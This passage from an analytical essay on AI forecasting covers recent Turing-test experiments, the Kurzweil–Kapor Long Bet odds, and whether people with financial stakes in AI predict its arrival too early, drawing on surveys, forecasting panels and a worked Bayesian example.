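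Other researchers have made the game harder, but on a small scale. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into group chats and found that participants still sometimes took a model for a person. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of one team member's private messages to have a system imitate that person in front of friends and colleagues. Interrogators chose the system over the real person in 7 of 20 rounds, and over a friend imitating the same person in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

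None of these experiments comes near the conditions of the Long Bet, which gives each of three chosen judges two hours with every candidate. In the longest San Diego test, the interrogator had 15 minutes for two witnesses, or about seven and a half minutes each, which is a sixteenth of the Long Bet's time. None of the researchers recruited AI experts as interrogators or let interrogators practise at length with feedback. Jones and Bergen list both as future work, along with conversations of an hour or more and rewards for correct verdicts.

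It is unclear how much the extra hours would matter. Llama's lower score after 15 minutes suggests that they would help the judges, but neither the interrogators in the longer San Diego test nor the AI judges in Hager and colleagues' study did steadily better as conversations grew longer. Expertise may matter more than time, because few people thought of using the methods that worked best in San Diego.

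### The odds on the Long Bet

Metaculus's 85% forecast of a pass under the bet's rules dates from 30 October 2025 and is based on 525 forecasters. Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, were much less sure. On 24 November 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two markets on the same question, at 52% and 55%. All these odds predate the publication of the 15-minute results in PNAS.

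Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers a test with a long conversation and judges who know what to look for and try to expose the machine, whether or not the test is part of the bet. On 17 October 2025, the estimate from 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029. The range ran from November 2026 to October 2033, so many forecasters thought a pass could easily come after Kurzweil's deadline. Metaculus showed only a 13% chance that a machine would pass Suleyman's $1 million test before 2030.

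Manifold's figures for a similar hard test are too erratic to be of much use. Its *AGI When?* market gave an expected year of 2032 on 14 December 2025, but 2046 by 9 May 2026. No experimental result from those five months would justify a fourteen-year delay.

The 85% also looks high because of how the bet is judged. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only the sessions that the Long Now Foundation arranges count. Even a perfect imitation could easily fail there if the committee requires more than one successful trial. To be fairly sure of winning, Kurzweil needs either a lenient committee or a machine that expert judges find more human than the people beside it, as students found GPT-4.5 after five minutes.

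## The argument that people with money in AI are poor judges of it

Kurzweil sells more books, Altman raises more money and Huang sells more chips when people believe that far more capable AI is coming soon. Critics conclude that such people are poor judges of it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People with a financial stake in AI gain when others believe it will soon become much more capable.
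2. People who gain from a belief tend to express it more often than the evidence warrants.
3. The damage that a failed forecast does to their reputation is too small, or comes too late, to correct this tendency.
4. Therefore, an early date from someone with a stake deserves less weight than the same date from an equally well-informed person without one.

A financial motive can be a reason to trust a forecast less, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. Huang's guess that AI would do well on every test by March 2029 could be right even though he profits from selling chips. Some critics go further and infer that AI is not coming soon, but the argument's premises don't support that. To argue for a later date, they need evidence about the technology.

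The trustworthiness of executives matters because few listeners can check their forecasts. Studies have repeatedly found that most people understand little about how AI works and rely on cues such as the opinions of prominent figures.

### Three ways a stake can mislead

The second premise covers different kinds of behaviour. One is strategic overstatement, in which a forecaster gives an earlier date than he believes because the early date pays. Winston's admission that his laboratory was locked into exaggeration when money was short sounds like an example. If strategic overstatement is common, forecasters should give later dates in internal e-mails or anonymous surveys than they do in public.

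In motivated belief, the forecaster sincerely believes the early date because he would gain if it were true, so he gives his colleagues and family the same date he gives in public. His date should change when his stake does. For example, he should give an earlier date after acquiring shares in an AI company than he did before.

Selection can make founders' forecasts earlier than those of other researchers even if nobody is biased. Imagine 100 researchers whose honest estimates for human-level AI are spread evenly, one for each year from 2030 to 2129. The ten with the earliest dates found companies, since hardly anybody starts a company to build something a century away. Journalists then interview the founders, so the public hears a middle estimate of about 2035, when the middle estimate among all 100 researchers is about 2080. Yet every founder is reporting a view he held before he had any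 stake. The founders could still be right, if the people who expect AI soonest are also the best informed.

Evidence against one of these explanations may not count against another. A founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, was accused of holding a relaxed view of AI's dangers because of money. He answered that he had argued for the same view in hundreds of comments and messages before he planned to start an AI company. Kurzweil also settled on 2029 long before he joined Google. Such a history is good evidence that the job did not create the belief, but it is also what we would expect from a selection effect, in which people who already hold the belief are more likely to take the job.

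Direct evidence about executives' private views is scarce. A journalist who covers the industry asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders of such companies really feared that AI could cause human extinction. The employee had discussed it with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings" and thought the concern was usually genuine. This is one anonymous insider's impression, and it is about how dangerous AI might be rather than when it will arrive, but it counts slightly against the idea that executives say one thing in public and believe another.

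### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made this argument in her much-discussed 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She wrote that social and political pressures systematically distort "timelines" (forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive), especially towards early dates.

Money was the most obvious pressure. The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that scientists would simulate a human brain within ten years, and his Human Brain Project later received €1.3 billion from the European Union. Nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019. Taylor reasoned that a project leader seeking a very large sum has to claim the project is worth it, and that an AI project is worth more if AI is possible soon.

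Fear of rivals also made early dates useful. Japan's plan for intelligent computers, which cost about $400 million by 1992, had alarmed other governments into spending more, though most observers later judged it a failure. Taylor compared this alarm to the "missile gap", the false belief in the United States that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. She had heard similar reasoning in conversations about AI risk. People told her that somebody else would soon build AGI carelessly, so careful people had to build it first and discuss their strategy in private. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the early date has any basis.

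Her third kind of evidence was how AI researchers treated their critics. They had shunned Dreyfus in the 1960s. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out on Twitter that a pioneer of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, now seemed to share his doubts about it. Researchers told Marcus that everyone already knew about its limits, that he should propose an alternative, or that he should raise his criticisms within the field instead of in the press. Taylor noted that none of this showed he was wrong. If critics had to have their own plan for building AGI before they could speak, the public would not hear the doubts of anyone else.

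This is the weakest part of the essay. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she quoted, replied that she had left out some context and that he was more sceptical about AGI than Marcus. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had also told Marcus to offer an alternative, regularly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Taylor added a note that she was criticizing the researchers' norms of debate, not accusing them of promoting early dates. But if prominent researchers were publicly giving late dates, their rudeness to Marcus is poor evidence of pressure to predict early ones.

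Readers also objected to the word "scam" because it suggests lying, whereas much of what Taylor described could be honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. She replied that she did not know how far the fraudster Bernie Madoff was aware of lying, only that he ran a pyramid scheme. Her point is fair as far as the victims are concerned, because listeners end up with the same wrong date either way. But the difference matters to anyone trying to find the error, because a forecaster's private e-mails would give a different date from his public one only if he were lying.

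Other readers thought someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about pressure towards late dates. In 2019, late dates were the respectable view among researchers, and those who remembered earlier funding cuts worried that hype would bring more. Researchers could also attract money by saying that ordinary AI would transform industry, while avoiding awkward questions about machines cleverer than people by saying that AGI was far away. Taylor answered that she could not have made that case as convincingly. Neither side measured the pressures, so the exchange did not settle which was stronger.

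She acknowledged that much of her argument depended on her own technical judgement. She wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found merit in the technical arguments for early AGI. The incentives explained why people might believe something she already considered false, but could not show that it was false.

Taylor ended with a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, and she wrote that "people are being duped into believing a lie". The ten years end in 2029, so the executives may still be wrong, but AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than most of their critics expected. One participant in the original discussion admitted six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical importance, and that the people promoting AI had been "directionally correct", whatever their incentives. Discounting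 the executives' forecasts in 2019 would have been reasonably cautious, but taking the opposite view because executives were promoting AI would have led to poor predictions.

### Tobacco, cryptocurrency and cars

In online debates, critics often compare AI executives with tobacco and cryptocurrency executives. They argue that asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when AGI will arrive is like asking a tobacco company whether smoking is safe or a cryptocurrency founder whether to buy his coin, because Altman has to tell investors an optimistic story. Some add that OpenAI could go bankrupt if investors stopped believing in AGI, so Altman would say it was close whatever he privately thought.

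The tobacco comparison implies that AI executives deliberately forecast earlier dates than they believe. Internal documents eventually showed that tobacco companies knew about dangers they denied in public. To support the same accusation against AI executives, a critic would need similar documents showing that the executives privately expected later dates.

The cryptocurrency comparison also fits motivated belief. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* predicts a financial collapse far larger than that of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022. FTX's founder had funded effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and after the exchange failed, people asked whether the movement's members had been "accomplices or victims". An executive who persuades himself and then his investors is partly an accomplice and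 partly a victim. However, the essay does not predict a similar moral scandal, and it assumes that AI is a bubble, which is part of what critics and executives disagree about.

Defenders of the executives compare them with carmakers rather than tobacco executives. They argue that it is reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. Executives of AI companies see new models before the public does and know how much computing power they have ordered. Tobacco executives were denying harm, whereas most of the AI forecasts are about what a product will be able to do, which its makers ought to know best.

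Critics reply that carmakers also gain by exaggerating, for instance when they want subsidies for research. Both sides have a point, because an executive's job gives him knowledge and a reason to mislead. Engineers who speak off the record are a better source, although many of them own shares in their employer, and a former employee who has sold those shares would be better.

Another defence of the forecasts is that investors have given AI companies enormous sums, even though they would lose money if the forecasts were wrong. This is real evidence that AGI is possible, but weak evidence that it is likely by a given date. If success would multiply an investment by 100, an investor who cares only about the average return needs only slightly more than a 1% chance of success to justify it. Investors can also profit from chatbots and programming tools without AGI ever arriving. And they sometimes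 overpay as a group, as they did for internet companies in the 1990s. Sceptics don't always bring prices down, because those who bet against an overpriced company can lose heavily if its price keeps rising before it falls.

### Promises about other technologies

Sociologists had studied the incentives behind technological promises long before Taylor's essay. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have worked on the subject since 2002, writes in *About the network* that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes".

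Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, examined hopes for transplanting animal organs into people. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. When Brown and Michael interviewed surgeons, researchers and regulators some years later, even former believers found the early optimism hard to understand. One researcher pointed to a drug company's hopes for a huge market in anti-rejection drugs. Another blamed the pressure to raise money and expected stem-cell research to disappoint in the same way.

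Brown and Michael used what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had called the certainty trough to explain who believes such promises. People who produce scientific knowledge are uncertain about it because they have watched experiments go wrong. Outsiders who oppose or compete with the technology are uncertain too. The people in between, who use the knowledge but did not produce it, are the most certain.

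The same scientist can move between these positions. In the laboratory he is a researcher and has doubts. When he meets investors he becomes a user of his own results and makes confident claims, without necessarily feeling any contradiction. This makes it hard to tell strategic overstatement from motivated belief, because his confidence varies with his audience although he never decides to mislead anyone. If AI companies follow the same pattern, their executives should be more certain about dates than the researchers who train the models.

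The evidence comes from a few interviews about a technology that had already disappointed people, and those interviewed were recalling their earlier hopes from memory. Surgeons have since put gene-edited pig hearts and kidneys into a few patients, beginning in 2022, so the technology was possible even though the company's date was wrong by decades. Turing's forecast for the year 2000 was wrong in much the same way.

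The French scholar Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, traces the cause to how new technology gets funded. A technology often needs money, new regulations and willing users before it works, so its promoters have to persuade people before they deliver anything. They can gain credibility by citing a "law" such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers and companies produce this growth, but calling it a law makes it sound inevitable. Kurzweil relied on similar growth, and the term "scaling laws" also suggests inevitability.

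Promoters also have to make conflicting claims. Joly and Le Renard (2021) point out that a promise is credible when it builds on experience, but promoters justify the effort by claiming that the technology is radically new. AI executives do both when they extrapolate from the steady improvement of past models to a machine unlike any before it.

A promise can also help make itself true. Joly recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because people predict its failure and withdraw their money. Similarly, if companies believe Huang and buy more chips, they can train larger models sooner, and his forecast becomes more likely. This complicates the critics' argument, because the people with the most at stake are also best placed to make their own forecasts come true. However, money speeds up only some kinds of progress, and an AI project may still lack an idea it needs.

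### Does reputation keep forecasters honest?

Executives have a reason not to exaggerate too much, since eventually nobody would believe them. Critics who rely on the third premise have to explain why this is not enough to restrain executives.

One explanation, from Brown and Michael, is that entrepreneurs profit as soon as a promise raises the value of their shares, while investors, patients and governments bear most of the losses if it fails later. By then the entrepreneurs may have moved on to a newer technology. Joly adds that people have learned to treat disappointment as normal. The consultancy Gartner popularized the "hype cycle", in which excitement about a new technology peaks, collapses and recovers to a moderate level. If every technology goes through this cycle, nobody has to answer for the promises that caused the excitement.

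Vague targets such as AGI protect forecasters as well. Kurzweil took a greater risk when he agreed to written rules for the Long Bet.

Reputation does restrain some people, including Schank, who warned against hype in 1984 although he had just founded a company. The third premise is therefore more plausible for forecasters who can sell their shares or change the subject before the date arrives than for those who expect to work in AI for decades.

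### Other people's incentives

Many early forecasts, including Turing's and Good's, came from people with no stake in a company. Simon and Minsky had a stake because they depended on grants, but they were not selling a product. People can therefore be much too optimistic without having shares or customers, so an executive's shares are not necessarily the reason he predicts an early date.

Academics and non-profit organisations also have incentives. Universities and think tanks receive more attention and funding when a technology seems to carry great opportunities and risks, since governments then want advice. Sceptics can be attached to their position too, since a critic who has built a career on the limits of AI loses some standing each time a new model overcomes one.

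Critics of MIRI, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, point out that it pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and that donations would probably stop if he announced that the risk was small. His defenders answer that AI companies pay comparable or larger sums. A researcher who works on catastrophic risks at OpenAI starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares, and the founders of a successful AI company can become billionaires. Money is therefore an unlikely reason for MIRI's staff to have chosen their side, though this does not show that they are unbiased.

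Yudkowsky has said that a donor gave him cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also noted that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, first in 2001, when he told a major donor that building AI as fast as possible might be dangerous. Such a gift can make a person financially independent, but it cannot undo a selection effect or remove the wish to keep the respect of like-minded friends, which may influence people more than money does.

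Forecasters' incentives differ in strength, and some favour the same answer, so they do not simply cancel out. A company's value may depend heavily on whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060, while the salary of a professor who works on computer vision seldom does. An organisation that warns about powerful AI and a company that sells it both become more important if powerful AI is close, so their agreement on an early date is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with opposing interests.

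### How much should a stake count?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a stake does to a forecast. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine will pass a strict Turing test within five years. An executive of an AI company then says that it will. The listener believes that the executive would say this with a probability of 0.9 if it were true, and of 0.7 even if it were false, because the early date is good for business. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

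(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24%

An independent expert makes the same forecast. The listener thinks the expert would say "within five years" with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The table gives the listener's probability after each statement, starting from 20% each time.

| Speaker and forecast | Probability of saying it if a pass is coming | Probability of saying it if not | Listener's new estimate |
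|---|---|---|---|
| Executive: within five years | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Independent expert: within five years | 0.7 | 0.2 | 47% |
| Executive: not that soon | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Independent expert: not that soon | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9% |

The executive's early date raises the listener's estimate only slightly, because his stake weakens the forecast as evidence. His late date is far more informative, because he had a reason to say the opposite. It lowers the estimate from 20% to 8%, a little further than the expert's late date does. Courts similarly give extra credit to a statement that damages the speaker's own interests.

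The calculation also limits the reply that insiders know more. The executive may know more than the expert, but if he would announce an early date almost regardless of the facts, listeners learn very little from his forecast.

An executive's early date would count against a pass only if he were more likely to give it when it was false. This could happen if a company close to a breakthrough kept quiet to avoid alerting its rivals, while a struggling company promised one to attract investors. If the executive had a 0.6 probability of giving an early date when the forecast was true and 0.8 when it was false, his statement would lower the estimate to 16%. A critic who treats executives' optimism as a bad sign needs some evidence of this pattern beyond their financial stake.

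Agreement among executives is weaker evidence than it seems. If five executives independently said "within five years", their forecasts would together raise the estimate to 47%, as much as the single independent expert's. But executives read the same research, compete for the same investors and react to each other's announcements. If all five would have said the same thing anyway, the last four forecasts add almost nothing to the first.

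Selection can mislead readers in a similar way even when no speaker is biased. Suppose a journalist questions ten independent experts of the kind in the table and, if any of them say "within five years", quotes one who does. At least one expert will almost certainly say it if a pass is coming, and there is about an 89% chance that one will even if it is not. A reader who knows how the journalist works should therefore raise the estimate only from 20% to 22%. The quoted expert is honest and well informed, but the reader learns little from him because the journalist could nearly always have found someone who would say the same.

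### Zuckerberg in July 2026

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had advanced more slowly than he expected. Meta builds such systems and spends heavily on them, so the remark seems to go against his interest. If statements against interest are more credible, it should count for more than another executive's prediction of rapid progress.

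Zuckerberg's remark is still much weaker than the executive's "not that soon" in the table. He was comparing progress with his own expectations, which may have been very high, and agents can miss a very early date and still arrive early. The remark is evidence that those expectations were too optimistic, but it is little evidence of whether a machine will pass a strict Turing test by 2029, because that test requires hours of conversation rather than the completion of long tasks.

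The remark goes against Zuckerberg's interest in attracting enthusiasm for Meta's AI, but he also had possible reasons to make it. If agents are difficult for everyone, Meta's own results look less disappointing. Saying that progress is slow may also help a company that wants lawmakers to leave AI alone. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg tried as early as 2014 to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings about AI, because he did not want politicians to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

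### Amodei in September 2026

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, is harder to fit to this argument. He called for slower development of the most advanced AI, with independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Delaying better models would presumably reduce Anthropic's sales, so in that respect the call goes against his interest.

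However, he was not proposing that Anthropic slow down alone. If all the leading companies slow down together, none of them loses customers to a faster rival, and each spends less on competing. New rules can also be harder on small competitors than on established companies. Anthropic did commit to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same, but that costs much less than stopping work. The company has also long presented itself as careful, so a warning helps its reputation with some customers and recruits.

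Warnings also attract attention. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media, where promises spread far beyond the people who fund research. Stories in which AI threatens everyone also assume that it works extremely well.

If warning of disaster were an effective way to sell AI products, more executives would do it, which is a good reason to doubt that those who do are mainly trying to sell theirs. In a compilation of public statements up to late 2024, the heads of the largest technology companies, apart from Musk, mostly dismissed or avoided the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Huang said he had never worried about the technology, and Nvidia's value still rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to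 humanity's continued existence, but he played down the danger as OpenAI grew. This evidence is not decisive, because a warning may help a specialist laboratory stand out while doing nothing for an established chipmaker, but it suggests that fear is not an especially profitable message for the industry as a whole.

Whether Amodei's call goes against his interest therefore depends on what people use it to support. It deserves some extra credit as evidence that he takes the dangers seriously, since he asked for limits that would also bind his own company. But it is no better than his ordinary forecasts as evidence that powerful AI is close. He wanted to slow development because he thought it was moving very fast, and investors in Anthropic would be happy to hear that. An Anthropic forecast would have to say that powerful AI was decades away to go against the company's interest, and it would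 be more convincing if the company was raising money at the time.

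## Whether forecasters with a stake have done worse

If a financial stake leads people to predict AI too early, their dates should prove too early more often, or by more years, than those of people without a stake. Enough forecasts about machine conversation have come due to check this roughly. Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score because many of the dates are still in the future, but researchers have surveyed people in different jobs to see whether those who earn their living from AI expect it sooner.

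### The dated forecasts

To score a forecast, we need the year in which the event happened. GPT-4.5 fulfilled Turing's 1950 forecast and passed a three-party test in the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen reported in March 2025, so 2025 can serve for both. A more generous scorer could say that Turing's forecast was fulfilled by Eugene Goostman's result in 2014. No machine has passed the strict test of the Long Bet, so it has no date yet.

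Turing expected a machine to pass his test in about 2000. Measured against 2025, that was about 25 years early. In 1952 he said it would take "at least 100 years", which means 2052 or later, so his second forecast was at least 27 years late.

This measure can show that a forecast of human-level AI was too early, but not that it was too late. A machine that matched people at everything could also pass the Turing test, so a forecast of such a machine for 1980 was at least 45 years early. A forecast for 2040 may still be right, regardless of the 2025 result in San Diego. The table therefore leaves out forecasts that put human-level AI in 2025 or later. Otherwise, Musk's failed prediction of a machine smarter than any single human in 2025 would get a perfect score.

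Where a forecaster gave a range, the table uses the midpoint, except for Amodei's short range. It counts Minsky's "generation" as 30 years.

| Forecaster and year | Financial stake | Target | Date given | Error against 2014 | Error against 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Slight | Five-minute game | About 2000 | 14 years early | 25 years early |
| Turing, 1952 | Slight | Any chance, "no questions barred" | 2052 or later | At least 38 late | At least 27 late |
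| Simon, 1960 | Research grants | Any human job | 1980 | At least 34 early | At least 45 early |
| Good, 1962 | None known | Machine able to design its successor | 1978 | At least 36 early | At least 47 early |
| Minsky, 1967 | Research grants | AI "substantially solved" | 1997 | At least 17 early | At least 28 early |
| Good, 1970 | None known | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | At least 20 early | At least 31 early |
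| Kurzweil, 1990 | Own companies, books | Undisputed pass | 2020–2070 | 31 late | 20 late |
| Loebner Prize organisers, 1991 | Publicity for the prize | Pass | 2001–2011 | 8 early | 19 early |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Own companies, books | Routine passes | 2029 | 15 late | 4 late |
| Kapor, 2002 | None obvious | No strict pass by the end of 2029 | 2030 or later | At least 16 late | At least 5 late |
| Amodei, 2023 | Heads an AI company | An hour as an educated person | 2025–2026 | Made after 2014 | 0 to 1 late |

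The table also omits the forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky, the ten-year goal that Moravec attributed to McCarthy, and the rumour about GPT-5. It leaves out McCarthy's own "five to 500 years" because almost no outcome could contradict it.

Six of the forecasts came from people with a clear stake. Their median error against 2025 is about 20 years, compared with 27 for the other five, if each "at least" counts as the minimum. The people with a stake did better on this measure mostly because of when they made their forecasts. Amodei was looking only two or three years ahead in 2023, so he could not have been 25 years early, while Turing was looking fifty years ahead.

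It is fairer to compare people who made similar forecasts at about the same time. Simon, who depended on grants, made a forecast in 1960 that was at least 45 years too early, and Good, who had no known stake, made one in 1962 that was at least 47 years too early. Minsky's 1967 forecast was at least 28 years too early, and Good's 1970 forecast at least 31. Kurzweil and Kapor both gave dates a few years too late for the short test, but they had the strict test in mind, and one of them will turn out to be right about that. None of these pairs suggests that a stake made the forecast worse. But three pairs are very few, and a professor's grants are a much weaker stake than an executive's shares.

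The table has other weaknesses. It is hand-picked from forecasts that people still remember, and a bold failure is easier to remember than a cautious guess. Turing, Good and Kurzweil supply six of the eleven rows. The targets range from five minutes of chat to a machine cleverer than anyone alive. Sceptics hardly appear, because they seldom name a date. Shannon gave no year, so nobody can calculate his error. Kapor is the exception because his bet required a date.

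A larger table would still have the problem that people with a stake usually know more. Amodei has the smallest error and probably the largest stake, but he had also watched language models improve from inside the companies that built them. His knowledge may have made his forecast more accurate while his stake made it less accurate, and the table shows only the combined result.

### Specialists in general AI

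Surveys and collected forecasts offer larger numbers, although they mostly show who expects AI sooner and not who is right. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the collection that Armstrong and Sotala had used by the forecasters' occupations. These are the median dates for human-level AI in predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Median date |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers in general AI | 2033 |
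| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

The most optimistic researchers in the two groups gave forecasts only about five years apart, but the forecasts of the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart. So the groups differ mainly in how many doubters they contain, as one would expect from a selection effect.

The futurists' forecasts are hard to explain by money alone. Most futurists did not build AI for a living, yet they expected it slightly sooner than the people who did. Some, like Kurzweil, sold books about the future, but a group can reach early dates without salaries from AI research. The people with the least connection to AI gave by far the latest dates, which could mean they were less biased or knew less.

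AI Impacts also mentions a survey in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers, so working with computers may affect people's forecasts less than having chosen to work on general AI.

None of the four median dates has arrived yet, but opinion elsewhere has moved towards the earlier ones. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. This makes the dates the specialists gave a decade earlier look less eccentric, though it does not prove them right.

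### The survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This target is harder than matching an average person, and much harder than passing a Turing test.

Surveys of similar researchers gave almost the same date in 2016 (2061) and 2022 (2060). *Forecasting AI Progress*, which covers 296 researchers surveyed in 2019, also reports 2060 for those contacted for the first time. Those who had already answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier. The timing alone cannot show whether this was due to new evidence, which is the obvious explanation, or to interest,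 because the same boom made researchers' skills more valuable and raised the stakes for many of them.

The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers for the year by which the chance of machines being able to do all tasks would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance within a given number of years. The median forecast was 17 years away (2040) with the first wording and 34 years away (2057) with the second. When they asked about the full automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast moved to 2116, although the two events seem nearly identical.

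These differences are as large as the gap between specialists in general AI and other AI researchers. They also let anyone with a stake easily mislead without lying. A company can quote the survey's 10% chance by 2027 to hurry investors, or its 2116 date to reassure regulators.

About 15% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, most of them for $50. To check whether they were typical, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Industry staff were 61% as common among those who answered. Women and highly cited researchers were also underrepresented.

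The people with the most obvious stake were therefore the least likely to answer, but this probably had little effect on the forecast date. If industry staff made up 33% of those who did not answer and 20% of those who did, which fits the reported ratio, they were about 31% of everyone invited. If they also expected the machines ten years sooner than academics did, on average, counting them at their full 31% share would make the average forecast only about one year earlier.

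It is less clear whether industry staff actually expected the machines sooner. Grace and colleagues report that most of the personal characteristics they checked had no statistically significant relation to people's answers, but they give no separate dates for industry and academia. They do give separate figures for how good or bad the consequences would be, and these differ only slightly. The median industry researcher put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 12.75%, against 10% for the median academic, and both put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5%.

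The forecast date depended more clearly on where respondents had studied. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected the machines about 11 years earlier than the others, a difference that is hard to explain by their pay. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect. Few respondents had a long-standing position to defend, since only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

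### Panels that include company staff

The Forecasting Research Institute has put AI-company employees on the same panel as outsiders and has questioned the panel regularly since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

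The institute compared the four groups of experts in pairs on questions where one answer clearly implies faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the institute concluded that the groups largely expect the same future. It found no support for the common belief that AI-company employees are especially optimistic and economists especially sceptical.

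This is good evidence against a large bias across the whole industry, but not against one at the leading companies. Suppose all the questions asked for dates, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 26 years, like the experts' dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. If everyone in the industry group gave dates ten years earlier than the other experts, about 150 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant. But only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If only those 20 gave dates ten years earlier, the industry average would move by less than three years, and about 30 comparisons would be significant. That is close to the 32 the institute found, so the result fits a strong bias at the leading companies about as well as it fits no bias.

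The companies' leaders do differ clearly from the panel. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert on the panel expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030. The gap could come from exaggeration or from selection. The institute would need the leaders' own answers to its questions to tell which.

The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, which became one of the panel's best-known figures. Readers pointed out that the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality, and the institute corrected its report. An expert could be quite sure that progress would not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, so this figure is not comparable with an executive's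 probability of AGI.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed a separate set of people between October 2025 and February 2026. They paid experts $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average. Economists gave rapid progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. People within each group disagreed much more than the groups did with one another.

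The groups differed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects American output to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expects 5.3%. Forecasts of high growth help AI companies justify large investments, even when the expected arrival date is the same. But the published medians for AI experts combine 27 people from industry with 25 policy researchers. Economists also know more about why earlier technologies spread slowly. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (about 3%) completed the survey, so the participants may not be typical of either profession.

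### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its organisers could score 38 of the questions by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated progress in AI.

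The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two other tests of knowledge and reading. A critic of the executives would turn to superforecasters, who have an excellent record and usually no stake in AI. Here their skill and independence did not make up for whatever they missed about the technology.

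Members of the public usually expect even less progress than experts do, as they did in 71% of the forecasts compared on the institute's current panel. For example, 23% of the experts but 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. If the experts prove too cautious again, most of the public will have been further off.

The executives have erred in the other direction. Musk's forecast for 2025, Amodei's about who would write most code and Suleyman's about turning $100,000 into $1 million had not come true by their deadlines. Amodei's forecast about an hour's conversation did better, at least on a loose reading. The executives were predicting what AI would do in the world, while the panels were often predicting test scores, and a model can master a mathematics benchmark long before it can run a business. These results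 therefore cannot show who would have done better on the same questions.

A direct test would compare forecasts by AI laboratory staff with those of equally experienced outsiders on questions whose answers are now known. No well-known study seems to have done this, and the 2022 tournament did not sort its participants by employer. The institute plans to continue its current panel until 2028 and track who is accurate. But the panel has only 20 people from the leading companies, so the institute may be able to detect only a large difference between them and the other forecasters.

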